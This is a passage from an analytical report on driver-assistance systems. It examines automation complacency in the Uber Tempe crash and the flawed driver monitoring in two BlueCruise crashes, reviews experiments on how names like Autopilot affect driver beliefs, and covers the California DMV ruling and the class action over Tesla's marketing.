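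Ignorance of the system's limitations is a poor explanation for the operator's inattention, and the NTSB explicitly ruled out knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and covered those limitations. Trainees practised on a closed course with motorised dummies representing pedestrians, including jaywalkers, and operators said they routinely met jaywalkers on the test routes. The company required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and it banned phones. News reports called the car "self-driving", and the operator had surely heard the phrase, but the job's requirements contradicted any suggestion that nobody needed to watch.

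The operator learned a different lesson from experience than from training. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times by then. If such a car killed someone once in 50,000 runs, an operator would have a 99.85 per cent chance of getting through 73 runs without a death. If the car were 20 times as dangerous, the chance would still be about 97 per cent. The 73 runs therefore gave the operator almost no evidence about the risk of a death, but they did give the operator many evenings on which looking away had no consequences.

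About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system warned that it was disengaging, and the operator took the wheel three seconds later. The operator could respond quickly to an alert, and may have come to rely on getting one. In the crash, the alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact. The operator's failure to act sooner was an omission error, and Uber's decision to delay the alarm made it much more likely.

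### Complacency and oversight

The NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning inadequate monitoring of an automated system, usually because the system rarely fails. It cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make its operator worse at catching the failures that remain.

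To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a car makes a dangerous error once in 100 runs and its supervisor catches 90 per cent of these errors, so one goes uncaught in every 1,000 runs. Engineers then make the car ten times as reliable, but the supervisor, who now sees very few errors, catches only half of them. One error now goes uncaught in every 2,000 runs, so the car and supervisor together are only twice as safe.

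It is less certain how well complacency explains the Tempe crash. The operator put the phone in the console before the drive began, which looks more like a settled habit than drifting attention. The habit may well have grown over the 73 runs, but the glance analysis covers only the final trip, so the evidence that it grew comes from research on other people. The videos prove overreliance but not overtrust, because no one knows how reliable the operator thought the car was.

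Uber could have stopped this, because it had a camera pointed at the operator. But supervisors rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The Tempe operator was therefore not an exception, and such infrequent checks probably missed others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's videos before the crash.

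In autumn 2017 Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would at least have made it awkward for the driver to watch television. After the crash Uber brought back the second person and installed a camera system that chimed and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

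The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak regulation of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system for ordinary buyers. Its hands-free mode works on mapped highways at up to 80 mph, and a camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in which a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in this mode hit stationary vehicles at night. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

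On 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph in San Antonio hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The car warned the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, the driver looked mostly at the screen, with three short glances at the road ahead. The NTSB puts the total length of these glances at no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another.

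During those five seconds the monitoring system rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Ford had defined distraction as looking away continuously for more than five seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and glanced forward for 0.2 seconds would watch the road 4 per cent of the time and never set off a warning.

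People are especially likely to miss rare events in such short glances. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which hazards appeared in 1 per cent of brief road scenes, and people missed obvious ones 57 per cent of the time. Drivers of ordinary cars have this problem too, but a car that steers itself makes it easier to drive with only short glances at the road.

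In Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, a Ford travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone struck a stopped car and pushed it into another, killing the drivers of both. For the last five seconds before the crash, the monitoring system recorded the Ford driver as looking at the road. A still image from the same camera shows the driver holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel, and the system could not distinguish between looking at the road and looking at an object in the same line of sight. Investigators estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. Prosecutors later charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence, Newsday reported.

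The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation, but the evidence for this is much stronger in San Antonio. That driver was apparently sober, had an otherwise clean record and ignored the road for long stretches while the car steered. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, holding a phone at 3 a.m. and going 27 mph over the limit, which would be dangerous in any car. The NTSB inferred overreliance there partly from the position of the phone, which it thought the driver had probably chosen to avoid warnings. That is possible, but people also hold phones in that position so they can see over them.

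Speed is a clearer design problem. Ford offered cruise control that follows speed limits, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it, and even with it they could set a speed up to 20 mph over the detected limit. The car's map listed the work zone's limit as 55 mph, so at its loosest setting it could have allowed 75 mph unless the camera had read the 45 mph signs. At 45 mph the driver would have had nearly eight seconds of clear view instead of about five, and the NTSB thought the car's collision warning and braking would have been more likely to help.

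The board made six new recommendations. It asked Ford to detect repeated short distractions, to distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, to require automatic emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on, and to tighten the speed settings. It asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring, crash notification and data recording in all new Level 2 cars, and the Department of Transportation to issue design guidelines. Ford stressed that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KVIA, and promised to consider the recommendations seriously. That defence doesn't address the problem, because the monitoring system worked as Ford designed it and still rated both drivers as attentive. NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise open when the board reported, according to Shepardson.

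### Is "hands-free" a misleading description?

None of the six recommendations concerns the system's name or Ford's advertising, and the NTSB does not blame them in either statement of probable cause. It routinely calls the mode "hands-free", including in the title of its report. It did object to the feature itself, because Ford allowed hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits.

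"Hands-free" is accurate, since drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but it omits the more important fact that they must keep their eyes on the road. People use a hands-free phone while doing something else, and a buyer could easily suppose that a hands-free car works the same way. The term probably does invite some inattention. But drivers would get the same impression from using the feature under any name, because after an hour with idle hands they already know that the car can steer without them. In San Antonio the driver was reading a screen, which is possible even with both hands on the wheel.

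The owner's manual, a less conspicuous part of Ford's description, may matter more. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control so that above 65 mph it would not slow for vehicles its sensors had never registered as moving, because signs and bridges could otherwise cause sudden false braking. In the manual, Ford told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times and warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not specifically mention this limit. Ford also wrote that emergency braking could detect stationary vehicles and worked up to the car's top speed, although it told investigators that it would not expect the braking to respond in conditions like those of the two crashes. Even an owner who read the whole manual could have overtrusted the car in this situation. The NTSB thought the San Antonio driver understood the system's limitations, but it never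 interviewed the driver, and thousands of miles of using BlueCruise would not necessarily have taught the driver that it might not slow for a parked car.

Drivers can also come up with a misleading name themselves. The Philadelphia driver told police that the car was in "auto drive" mode, a phrase closer to "Autopilot" than to "BlueCruise". One remark from a drunk driver after a crash is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can overestimate what a car does even when the brand name is modest.

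The Tempe crash is the stronger evidence that inattention doesn't require a misleading name. The operator had weeks of training, was forbidden to use a phone and had the job of keeping watch, but still stopped watching after many uneventful runs with almost nobody checking. Where those conditions hold, a misleading name can only add to inattention that would occur anyway. Three crashes aren't enough to determine how much it adds.

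Comparing Ford's crash record with Tesla's doesn't answer the question either. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA and Ford reported 35, but 83 per cent of Tesla's reports came through its data link. Ford, by contrast, learned of the San Antonio crash from a post on an owners' forum and of the Philadelphia crash from a call by NTSB investigators.

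## Experiments on the names of driver-assistance systems

The crash investigations could not separate the effect of the name "Autopilot" from the effects of the car itself. Experiments can, by giving people different names for the same system and comparing what they think and do. A name contributes to a crash only if it changes what drivers believe, that belief changes how they drive, and the changed driving causes a collision. Researchers have often tested whether names change beliefs, but they have rarely observed how people drive afterwards and have almost never studied the effect on crashes.

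### What a name suggests to strangers

The best-known test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers. In late 2018 it surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone. Teoh analysed the answers in *What's in a name?* (2020). Each driver heard the names of two systems, drawn at random from five Level 2 systems then on sale, and judged whether various activities would be safe with each system on. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), respondents received no information about the systems other than their names, not even the makes of car.

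*Study: Tesla Autopilot misleading, overestimated more than similar technology* (Sumagaysay, 2019) reports a survey in which about 800 people judged each system's name. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33 per cent for Nissan's ProPilot Assist, 27 per cent for both BMW's Driving Assistant Plus and Cadillac's Super Cruise, and 21 per cent for Traffic Jam Assist, a name that Audi and Acura used. Autopilot led ProPilot Assist by 15 points, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 5. Autopilot also ranked highest for every other activity on the list, including texting and reading a book. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot on, compared with 3 per cent for the other systems.

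Respondents were randomly assigned to hear one of the names, so the name must have caused the difference. But their answers may have reflected what they knew about Tesla's Autopilot rather than what the word "autopilot" means to them. Although the interviewers never mentioned Tesla, Autopilot was famous by 2018, and some respondents had surely seen videos of people using it with their hands off the wheel.

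The answers also had little to do with how the systems worked. Super Cruise was the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving, yet only 27 per cent of drivers thought this was safe. A fifth thought they could let go of the wheel with Traffic Jam Assist, despite its plain name, so some of the error would exist under any name.

Tesla objected, correctly, that the survey did not represent its owners or people with experience of Autopilot. Only 9 to 20 per cent of respondents said they had at least one crash-avoidance technology, and fewer had driven a car with a Level 2 system. IIHS replied that it had set out to learn what the names suggest to the general public. Those impressions matter when people are choosing or borrowing a car, but the survey doesn't show what an owner believes after reading the manual and driving for a month.

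A newer British survey recorded how many people didn't know, which makes a large difference. The polling company Ipsos questioned 2,186 people aged 16 to 75 for the UK Department for Transport in March 2025. *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports the results. One question was how attentive a driver must be with each system on. The right answer for every system is fully attentive.

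| Name | No attention | Some attention | Full attention | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 12% | 32% | 33% | 23% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 4% | 39% | 36% | 21% |
| Autopilot | 7% | 35% | 35% | 23% |
| SuperCruise | 5% | 25% | 34% | 36% |
| BlueCruise | 4% | 23% | 27% | 47% |

The name Autopilot misled 42 per cent of people and BlueCruise only 26 per cent, but no more people were right about BlueCruise than about Autopilot. More of them just didn't know. Among those who gave an answer, 55 per cent were wrong about Autopilot, 49 per cent about BlueCruise and 47 per cent about SuperCruise, so most of the difference disappears. A suggestive or famous name seems mainly to make people who would otherwise have no idea what a system does think they know, and get it wrong. That is still harmful, because people who realise they don't know might look it up.

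Tesla's addition of "(Supervised)" to Full Self-Driving did not change the total share of wrong answers, which stayed at 44 per cent. But the share who made the worst mistake, thinking the driver need pay no attention, fell from 12 to 4 per cent, and the share who thought drivers could take their hands off the wheel fell from 32 to 22 per cent. The gap between Autopilot and Co-pilot on the hands question was similar, at 35 per cent for Autopilot and 22 per cent for Co-pilot. The wording of the question differed slightly between the two names ("is allowed to" for Autopilot, "can" for Co-pilot), but probably not enough to explain a 13-point gap.

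People who had driven with at least one driver-assistance feature were wrong about Autopilot more often than people who had not (50 per cent compared with 34 per cent). This doesn't prove that experience caused the mistakes, because the experienced group included more young people and more men, who made more mistakes in general, and the feature might have been only a parking aid. Interviews by Salehi et al. (2025) are more reassuring, as most participants' early understanding was consistent with the systems, but there were worrying gaps in their understanding of Autopilot's limits in city driving.

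Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tested whether better names help people understand these systems. Their participants were 37 employees of Germany's federal highway research institute who did not work on cars. One group saw dashboard displays with descriptive German names, such as "Assisted Mode", and short reminders of the driver's duties. The other saw English marketing-style names, such as "Premium Cruise", and no reminders. The first group answered 73 per cent of questions about the driver's role correctly, compared with 50 per cent for the second. On questions about which side activities drivers may engage in, such as watching a film, the scores were 53 and 44 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a sample.

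Even the positive result is hard to attribute to the names, because the reminders changed along with them and more than half of the descriptive group said they had relied on the reminders. Before the test, all participants had also read the institute's explanation of assisted, automated and autonomous driving, so the descriptive names repeated words they had just learned. Buyers in a showroom won't have read that explanation.

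It is therefore well established that a name changes what people with no experience of a system believe about it, but it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the word and how much from the product's fame.

### AutonoDrive and DriveAssist

Experiments can avoid the influence of a famous name by using invented ones. Singer and Jenness (2020) used two invented names in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, an experiment for the research foundation of AAA, the American motoring organisation. Singer, Tefft and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2024 as *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System in Relation to Branding*.

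In one experiment, 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system learned about Super Cruise, which was called "AutonoDrive" for half of them and "DriveAssist" for the other half. Both groups used the same Cadillac, with its logos covered. In each group, a third read a printed guide, a third watched a video, and a third rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system. The drivers filled in one questionnaire after this training and another after driving about 31 miles of motorway with the system on and a researcher beside them.

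In the first questionnaire, 88 of the 90 participants correctly chose the statement that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. The groups differed in what they thought the car could do and what they felt willing to do in it.

| Share of each group | DriveAssist, before drive | AutonoDrive, before drive | DriveAssist, after drive | AutonoDrive, after drive |
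|---|---|---|---|---|
| More willing to eat at the wheel with the system on | 27% | 65% | 40% | 73% |
| More willing to hold a phone conversation in the hand | 13% | 45% | 22% | 45% |
| Expect it to avoid a car moving over from the next lane | 4% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| Expect it to slow for a tight curve when set too fast | 27% | 56% | 62% | 67% |

AAA's (2020) press release wrongly describes the "before" figures as coming from after the drive. Participants did answer the question about the name after the drive, and 42 per cent of the AutonoDrive group thought it made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11 per cent of the DriveAssist group. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they can see that it misleads. That is possible, but they compared whole groups, and the people who thought the name exaggerated the system's abilities may not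 be the same people who overestimated the system.

George McGee, the driver in the Key Largo crash, also knew that driving was his job but was wrong about which obstacles the car would brake for. In the British survey, people who were given only a system's name were often wrong about the driver's duties as well. Instruction seems to correct beliefs about the driver's role fairly easily, but not inflated beliefs about what the car can do.

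The table does not isolate the effect of the name, because Singer and Jenness changed nearly everything else too. The DriveAssist guide called the system "a driver assistance technology" and told drivers not to use a hand-held device. The AutonoDrive guide left out that instruction, promised a car that "makes you feel like you're riding on rails", and showed a smiling driver with hands behind the head. In the AutonoDrive video, the narrator sounded energetic until the limitations came up, then read them quickly and flatly. The demonstrator in the AutonoDrive car threw both hands in the air and personally vouched for the system. Singer and Jenness say they cannot tell how much the name contributed. They could have found out by adding two groups, one given the AutonoDrive name with the DriveAssist materials and one given the reverse.

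The AAA study also describes the two sets of materials as equally accurate, differing only in emphasis, and AAA concluded that manufacturers must give information that is balanced as well as accurate. But the AutonoDrive guide called the system "self-driving" and "autonomous", and no Level 2 system is either. The experiment came closer to testing a false label with correct small print, a combination also found in some real advertising.

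Dixon's *Autonowashing* (2020) uses the term "autonowashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for the gap between how companies and the media present vehicle automation and what it can do. The term fits the AutonoDrive materials better than "misleading name" because it also covers the photograph and the tone of voice. It applies to careless headlines as well as brochures. But calling something autonowashing doesn't establish that anyone believed it or drove differently because of it.

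### How long the impression lasts

The drive had a large effect on participants' beliefs. Before it, 27 per cent of the DriveAssist group thought the system would slow for a tight curve; half an hour later, 62 per cent did. This increase was larger than the difference the upbeat materials had produced, yet the drive gave participants no evidence for the belief. They drove on a quiet motorway in dry daylight and rarely met anything that would have tested what they believed. Singer and Jenness suspect that a generally pleasant drive improved people's opinion of the system in every respect. The groups differed on all eight collision scenarios in the questionnaire before the drive but on only three afterwards, largely because the cautious group had become more confident.

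Singer and Jenness review two earlier studies that help explain this. Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave each of 51 people a correct, an overstated or an understated description of adaptive cruise control, then had them drive a simulator three times over six weeks. Their beliefs became more accurate, and those who had read the overstated description ended up trusting the system least. Beggiato and colleagues (2015) had 15 people drive a real car ten times over two months. The drivers tended to forget the limitations they had heard about in training but never encountered.

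So the effect of an inflated description seems to depend on whether the driver experiences the system's failures. Drivers whose system brakes badly in traffic every week will soon stop believing the advertising. They won't get that warning from a system that handles motorways well for years and then fails to slow for a parked truck, which is the kind of failure that kills people. The effect of a modest description may also fade. On that evidence, a DriveAssist owner who has driven a thousand uneventful miles could end up believing much the same as an AutonoDrive owner.

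### What people did at the wheel

AutonoDrive drivers had both hands away from the wheel for 88 per cent of the time that researchers coded from video, compared with 77 per cent for DriveAssist drivers. Within about a mile of first switching the system on, the figures were 81 and 61 per cent. AutonoDrive drivers also kept their feet away from the pedals for 70 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for DriveAssist drivers. These differences in behaviour are the best evidence so far that a description changes how people drive on a public road.

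But Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so a driver whose hands are resting on the door is using it as intended, and may also be copying a demonstrator who did the same. Singer and Jenness published no comparison of where the two groups looked, which would have been much better evidence of how well they supervised the system. The groups hardly differed in how fast they drove or how much they used the system.

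Near the end of the outward leg, the system handed control back without notice because its map ran out. This was the closest thing to a safety test in the experiment. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's online summary (2020) lists as a key finding that AutonoDrive drivers were more likely to take five seconds or more to respond (23 per cent, against 6 per cent in the other group, or about nine people against two). The statistical test in the report itself used a cut-off of four seconds and found no significant effect of branding (*p* = 0.22). The researcher in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take the wheel, and some may have been waiting for this instruction. The result is only a hint of a dangerous effect.

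The form of training did make a significant difference here. People who had ridden along on a demonstration were the least likely to respond within four seconds, whichever name they had learned. They had watched the system drive itself without trouble, which may have reassured them more than any wording.

A German simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) measured where drivers looked and how they reacted. Participants read an introduction to a Level 3 system that was written either to raise or to lower their trust in it. Those who read the trust-raising version spent longer looking at another task, intervened less when the automation behaved questionably, reacted more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. However, crashing is harmless in a simulator, and Level 3 systems let drivers look away from the road. The experiment also varied the whole introduction,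 not just the system's name.

### Owners

The name of a driver-assistance system explains much less of the overtrust among people who regularly use the system in a car they have bought, and they are the ones at risk. In an IIHS survey of about 200 regular users of each of three systems, 53 per cent of Super Cruise users, 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving (*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 2022).

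In the 2018 survey, non-owners were far more willing to let go of the wheel with "Autopilot" than with "Super Cruise". Among owners, Super Cruise led Autopilot by 11 points. The two surveys asked different questions, and with 200 people in a group, that gap is only just larger than chance could produce. Still, Autopilot's lack of a clear lead suggests that the name isn't the main influence on owners.

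The systems' design is the obvious alternative explanation. Super Cruise lets drivers keep their hands off the wheel for long stretches, and ProPILOT Assist does not. IIHS thought that design and marketing had both probably contributed. Although the name Super Cruise is modest, Cadillac's television commercials showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. The owners also differed in age and sex. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, and both groups were mostly men, while ProPILOT owners were split about evenly between men and women. People who want to do other things while driving, such as eating, may also choose a hands-free car for that reason.

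Users of all three systems said they were more likely to do things like eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted. About 40 per cent of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart. Both systems do this when a driver keeps ignoring warnings, though some respondents had confused it with an ordinary interruption. These findings are self-reported, but they suggest that overreliance is common whether a system's name is bold or modest.

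There is therefore moderate evidence that the beliefs people form from a system's description as a whole affect their behaviour, but very little that beliefs formed from the name alone do. The IIHS survey that isolated the name's effect was done by telephone and did not measure driving. Singer and Jenness did measure driving, but could not separate the name's effect from that of the rest of the description.

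### From behaviour to crashes

No naming experiment has measured real crashes, which are too rare for an ordinary experiment to detect a difference. Suppose that cars with a modestly named system crash once in 5 million miles, and that a bolder name raises the rate by half, which would be a serious effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, an experiment would need around 80 crashes under the modest name and 120 under the bold one, or about 400 million miles of driving with each. The 90 drivers in the AutonoDrive experiment drove fewer than 3,000 miles in total.

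Drivers who look away crash more, and many of the Autopilot crashes that federal investigators studied involved a hazard in plain view for five seconds or longer. There is no estimate of how many of those drivers would have been watching the road if the system had had another name. When the American regulator wrote that "Autopilot" may lead drivers to trust the system too much, surveys gave reasonable support for that belief, but there was almost no evidence about the size of any effect on deaths.

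Manufacturers have data from hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A company that renamed a system without changing its software or attention checks could use the data it already collects to run the missing experiment on the effect of the name alone. It would have to study new buyers, because existing owners would still remember the old name.

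## The California ruling against Tesla and other rules on what a driving system may be called

A regulator can act against a product name without knowing how many crashes it causes. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the companies that build and sell cars in the state, and it can suspend a licence over misleading advertising. In its case against Tesla, the department had to show that the company's words misled people about what the cars could do, but not that they led any driver to look away from the road. The case therefore provides little evidence about how such mistaken beliefs affect driving.

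### The words at issue

The California DMV objected to the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which Tesla used from May 2021 in its written marketing, mostly on its website (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It also objected to Tesla's description of a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published this, and the department says they still can't.

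The sentence about the driver's seat is harder to defend than either name. A company can say that a name is a metaphor or describes an ambition, but with this sentence it tells buyers that the person in the driver's seat doesn't need to do anything, which is wrong for a Level 2 system.

The department began investigating in 2021 and filed formal accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023. Between those dates, California's legislature passed a law that specifically bans carmakers from deceiving people about how autonomous their vehicles are. The department relied on that law and on older consumer protection statutes, according to Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*.

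Tesla failed to have the case dismissed in June 2024, in a ruling that did not address the merits, Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reported. Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge in Oakland, held that the department should be allowed to present its full evidence, according to WardsAuto. The hearing ran from 21 to 25 July 2025. The department planned to call two witnesses, the officer who investigated the advertising and a legal expert on automation who sits on an SAE standards committee. Tesla hired a polling expert. The judge issued a proposed decision on 20 November for the department to review.

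### What a reasonable person would believe

Electrek, a trade site that has long criticised how Tesla markets these systems, gives the fullest press account of the judge's reasoning in *FSD false advertising case*. The judge looked at the marketing and at surveys of people who had seen it, and treated the two names differently.

Tesla has long maintained that "Autopilot" refers to the system in an aircraft, which does most of the flying but still needs a pilot. That describes an aircraft autopilot fairly, but car buyers have to know how pilots work to understand the name that way. A pilot at cruising altitude also usually has far longer to react than a driver approaching a parked truck. The judge accepted that the word was not "unambiguously false" but still found it unlawful, because a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant, undivided attention.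 The judge placed Tesla's use of the word in "a long but unlawful tradition" of companies using ambiguity to mislead people while keeping some deniability. On this reasoning, a name that can be read accurately is still unlawful if it is likely to mislead reasonable people.

The judge called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. The British survey of system names gives that argument some support, since few respondents thought the name meant that the driver need pay no attention. But many more thought some attention was enough, so they didn't take the name literally but still held a dangerous belief.

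Tesla could also point out that it had warned drivers, in the manual and through messages in the car, to stay attentive. The department argued that disclaimers and fine print elsewhere do not protect a company whose prominent terms mislead, and it won the case despite the warnings. Timing helps explain the outcome, because an advertising rule has to address what buyers believed when they made the purchase. They see the name and the sales copy before paying, but may read the manual weeks later or never.

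The experiments on names give more support to disclaimers than the department did, since people who received clear instruction understood the driver's role correctly. But few buyers get that kind of instruction before their first drive.

### Tesla's other defences

Tesla said that the sentence about the driver's seat described what it intended to build. The judge pointed out that the sentence was in the present tense, which weakened this defence. Tesla's marketing had also suggested that only "legal reasons" prevented full autonomy, which implies that the engineering was finished.

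In a response filed in December 2023, Tesla said the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016, and that the company had relied on the department's "implicit approval", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The complaint has some force as a matter of fairness, because a company that has built a brand for years with its regulator's knowledge can reasonably ask why the rules have changed. But buyers didn't know about the department's silence, so it could not have made the names any clearer to them. The sentence about the driver's seat also dates only from May 2021, and the investigation began that same year.

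Tesla said that an order to stop using the names would violate the First Amendment. American law gives little protection to misleading commercial speech, so this defence depends mostly on whether the names mislead.

Tesla later argued that the department never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars could safely drive without a human at the wheel. Crash investigators also lacked that kind of evidence. Yet Tesla's own poll found that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused about the systems' capabilities because of their names, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, which came up in the Key Largo case, only about 7 per cent of drivers thought the car could drive itself. Both figures can be right, because being partly confused is a much milder mistake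 than believing that the car needs no driver. Tesla can fairly say that few people hold the extreme belief, but the judge was asking about the milder mistake, which is enough to lead a driver to glance at a phone.

### The penalty and the end of "Autopilot"

The judge proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian", and the judge answered that without such a threat there was no reason to expect the company to stop. The judge considered making Tesla repay customers but decided against it because the case had not established any measurable financial harm.

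On 16 December 2025 the department adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturer's licence, which would have stopped work at a Fremont factory with around 20,000 employees. It gave Tesla 60 days, until 14 February 2026, to deal with its use of "Autopilot", or it would suspend the dealer licence for 30 days. The 60-day figure comes from the department's own announcement. Some press accounts gave a different deadline, such as the 90 days reported in Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025).

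Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the California DMV filed its accusations. On 17 February 2026, the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

Tesla went further than the order required. In January 2026 it discontinued Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada. It also stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a one-time $8,000 and offered it only by subscription at $99 a month, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing*. Electrek suspects that the ruling gave Tesla a convenient reason to steer customers toward the paid product.

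The judge had called "Autopilot" ambiguous and "Full Self-Driving" plainly false, yet the product still on sale is the second one, now named "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The British survey suggests that adding "Supervised" improved the name, because it made the worst misunderstanding rarer. But about as many people were wrong about the new name as about "Autopilot", so buyers who switch from Autopilot are not getting a product with a clearer name.

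Tesla then challenged the ruling in the Superior Court of California, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. In its complaint, dated 13 February 2026, Tesla says the department "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser. Since Tesla had already changed its marketing, the suit is mainly about the label. Electrek and its readers suggest that Tesla wants the label removed because it helps people suing over crashes, and because Tesla tells investors it will run robotaxis and does not want an official finding that its self-driving claims were false. Both explanations are plausible, but they are outsiders' guesses.

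### The buyers who sued as a class

A group of customers made a similar complaint in federal court, with much less success so far. The lead plaintiff, Thomas LoSavio, paid Tesla $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and $3,000 for Full Self-Driving in early 2017. LoSavio sued in 2022, claiming to have relied on two statements. One was that every new Tesla had the hardware needed for full self-driving "at a safety level substantially greater than that of a human driver". The other was Musk's October 2016 prediction that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

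A good deal of evidence goes against the hardware statement. Musk said on a 2024 earnings call that, for those who had bought the package, "we're going to have to upgrade people's hardware 3 computer." Tesla had not applied for permission to deploy anything at Level 3 or above in California. The plaintiff's expert said that the sensors in every version of the hardware had trouble with bad weather.

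Under California's consumer statutes, a court can presume that buyers relied on a statement if a reasonable person would consider it important and be misled by it. But in a class action, the court can presume this for the whole class only if the company exposed the whole class to the statement. This is easy to show for words on a package, which every purchaser sees, and possible for a very large advertising campaign. Tesla sold its cars without dealers and without television or magazine advertisements, so neither of these standard ways to show exposure was available.

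The hardware statement was on the Autopilot page of Tesla's website from October 2016 to August 2024. Buyers didn't have to open that page, but it was the main source of detailed information about the packages, and typically the only written one from Tesla. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025), Judge Rita Lin thought it reasonable to infer that almost everyone who spends thousands of dollars on a package reads the seller's description first. Tesla produced figures showing that only a few thousand people a month visited the page and a related blog post. According to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025), a legal blog's summary of the order, Lin answered that many people visit the site for reasons other than buying the package, so the totals did not show what share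 of buyers had read the page.

Lin ruled out the cross-country statement by the same reasoning and would not presume that the buyers had seen it. Musk had made it once at a press conference and three times on Twitter, where one of the tweets drew about 2,000 engagements and another about 300. His account now has more than 200 million followers. A chief executive's false remark can be widely reported years later and still have reached few of the people who bought the car, so it may not explain what drivers believe.

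Lin certified two classes seeking damages and one seeking an order against future claims. The damages classes were much narrower than the full group of Full Self-Driving buyers. Most notably, they left out buyers who had accepted Tesla's arbitration agreement.

On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed all three certifications. The three judges said there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Buyers could complete a purchase without visiting the Autopilot page, so the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was true. Its memorandum is unpublished and is not binding in other cases, according to Ehsan's *Tesla Just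 Won in Court* (2026). Drivers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

The practical effect is still large, because few people will hire a lawyer who costs more than the $8,000 they could recover. The plaintiffs can try again with a class limited to people who can show they saw the statement, but that class would be smaller and harder to assemble.

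### Why the results differed

It is tempting to read these as two courts disagreeing about whether Tesla misled people. They were answering different questions about different words.

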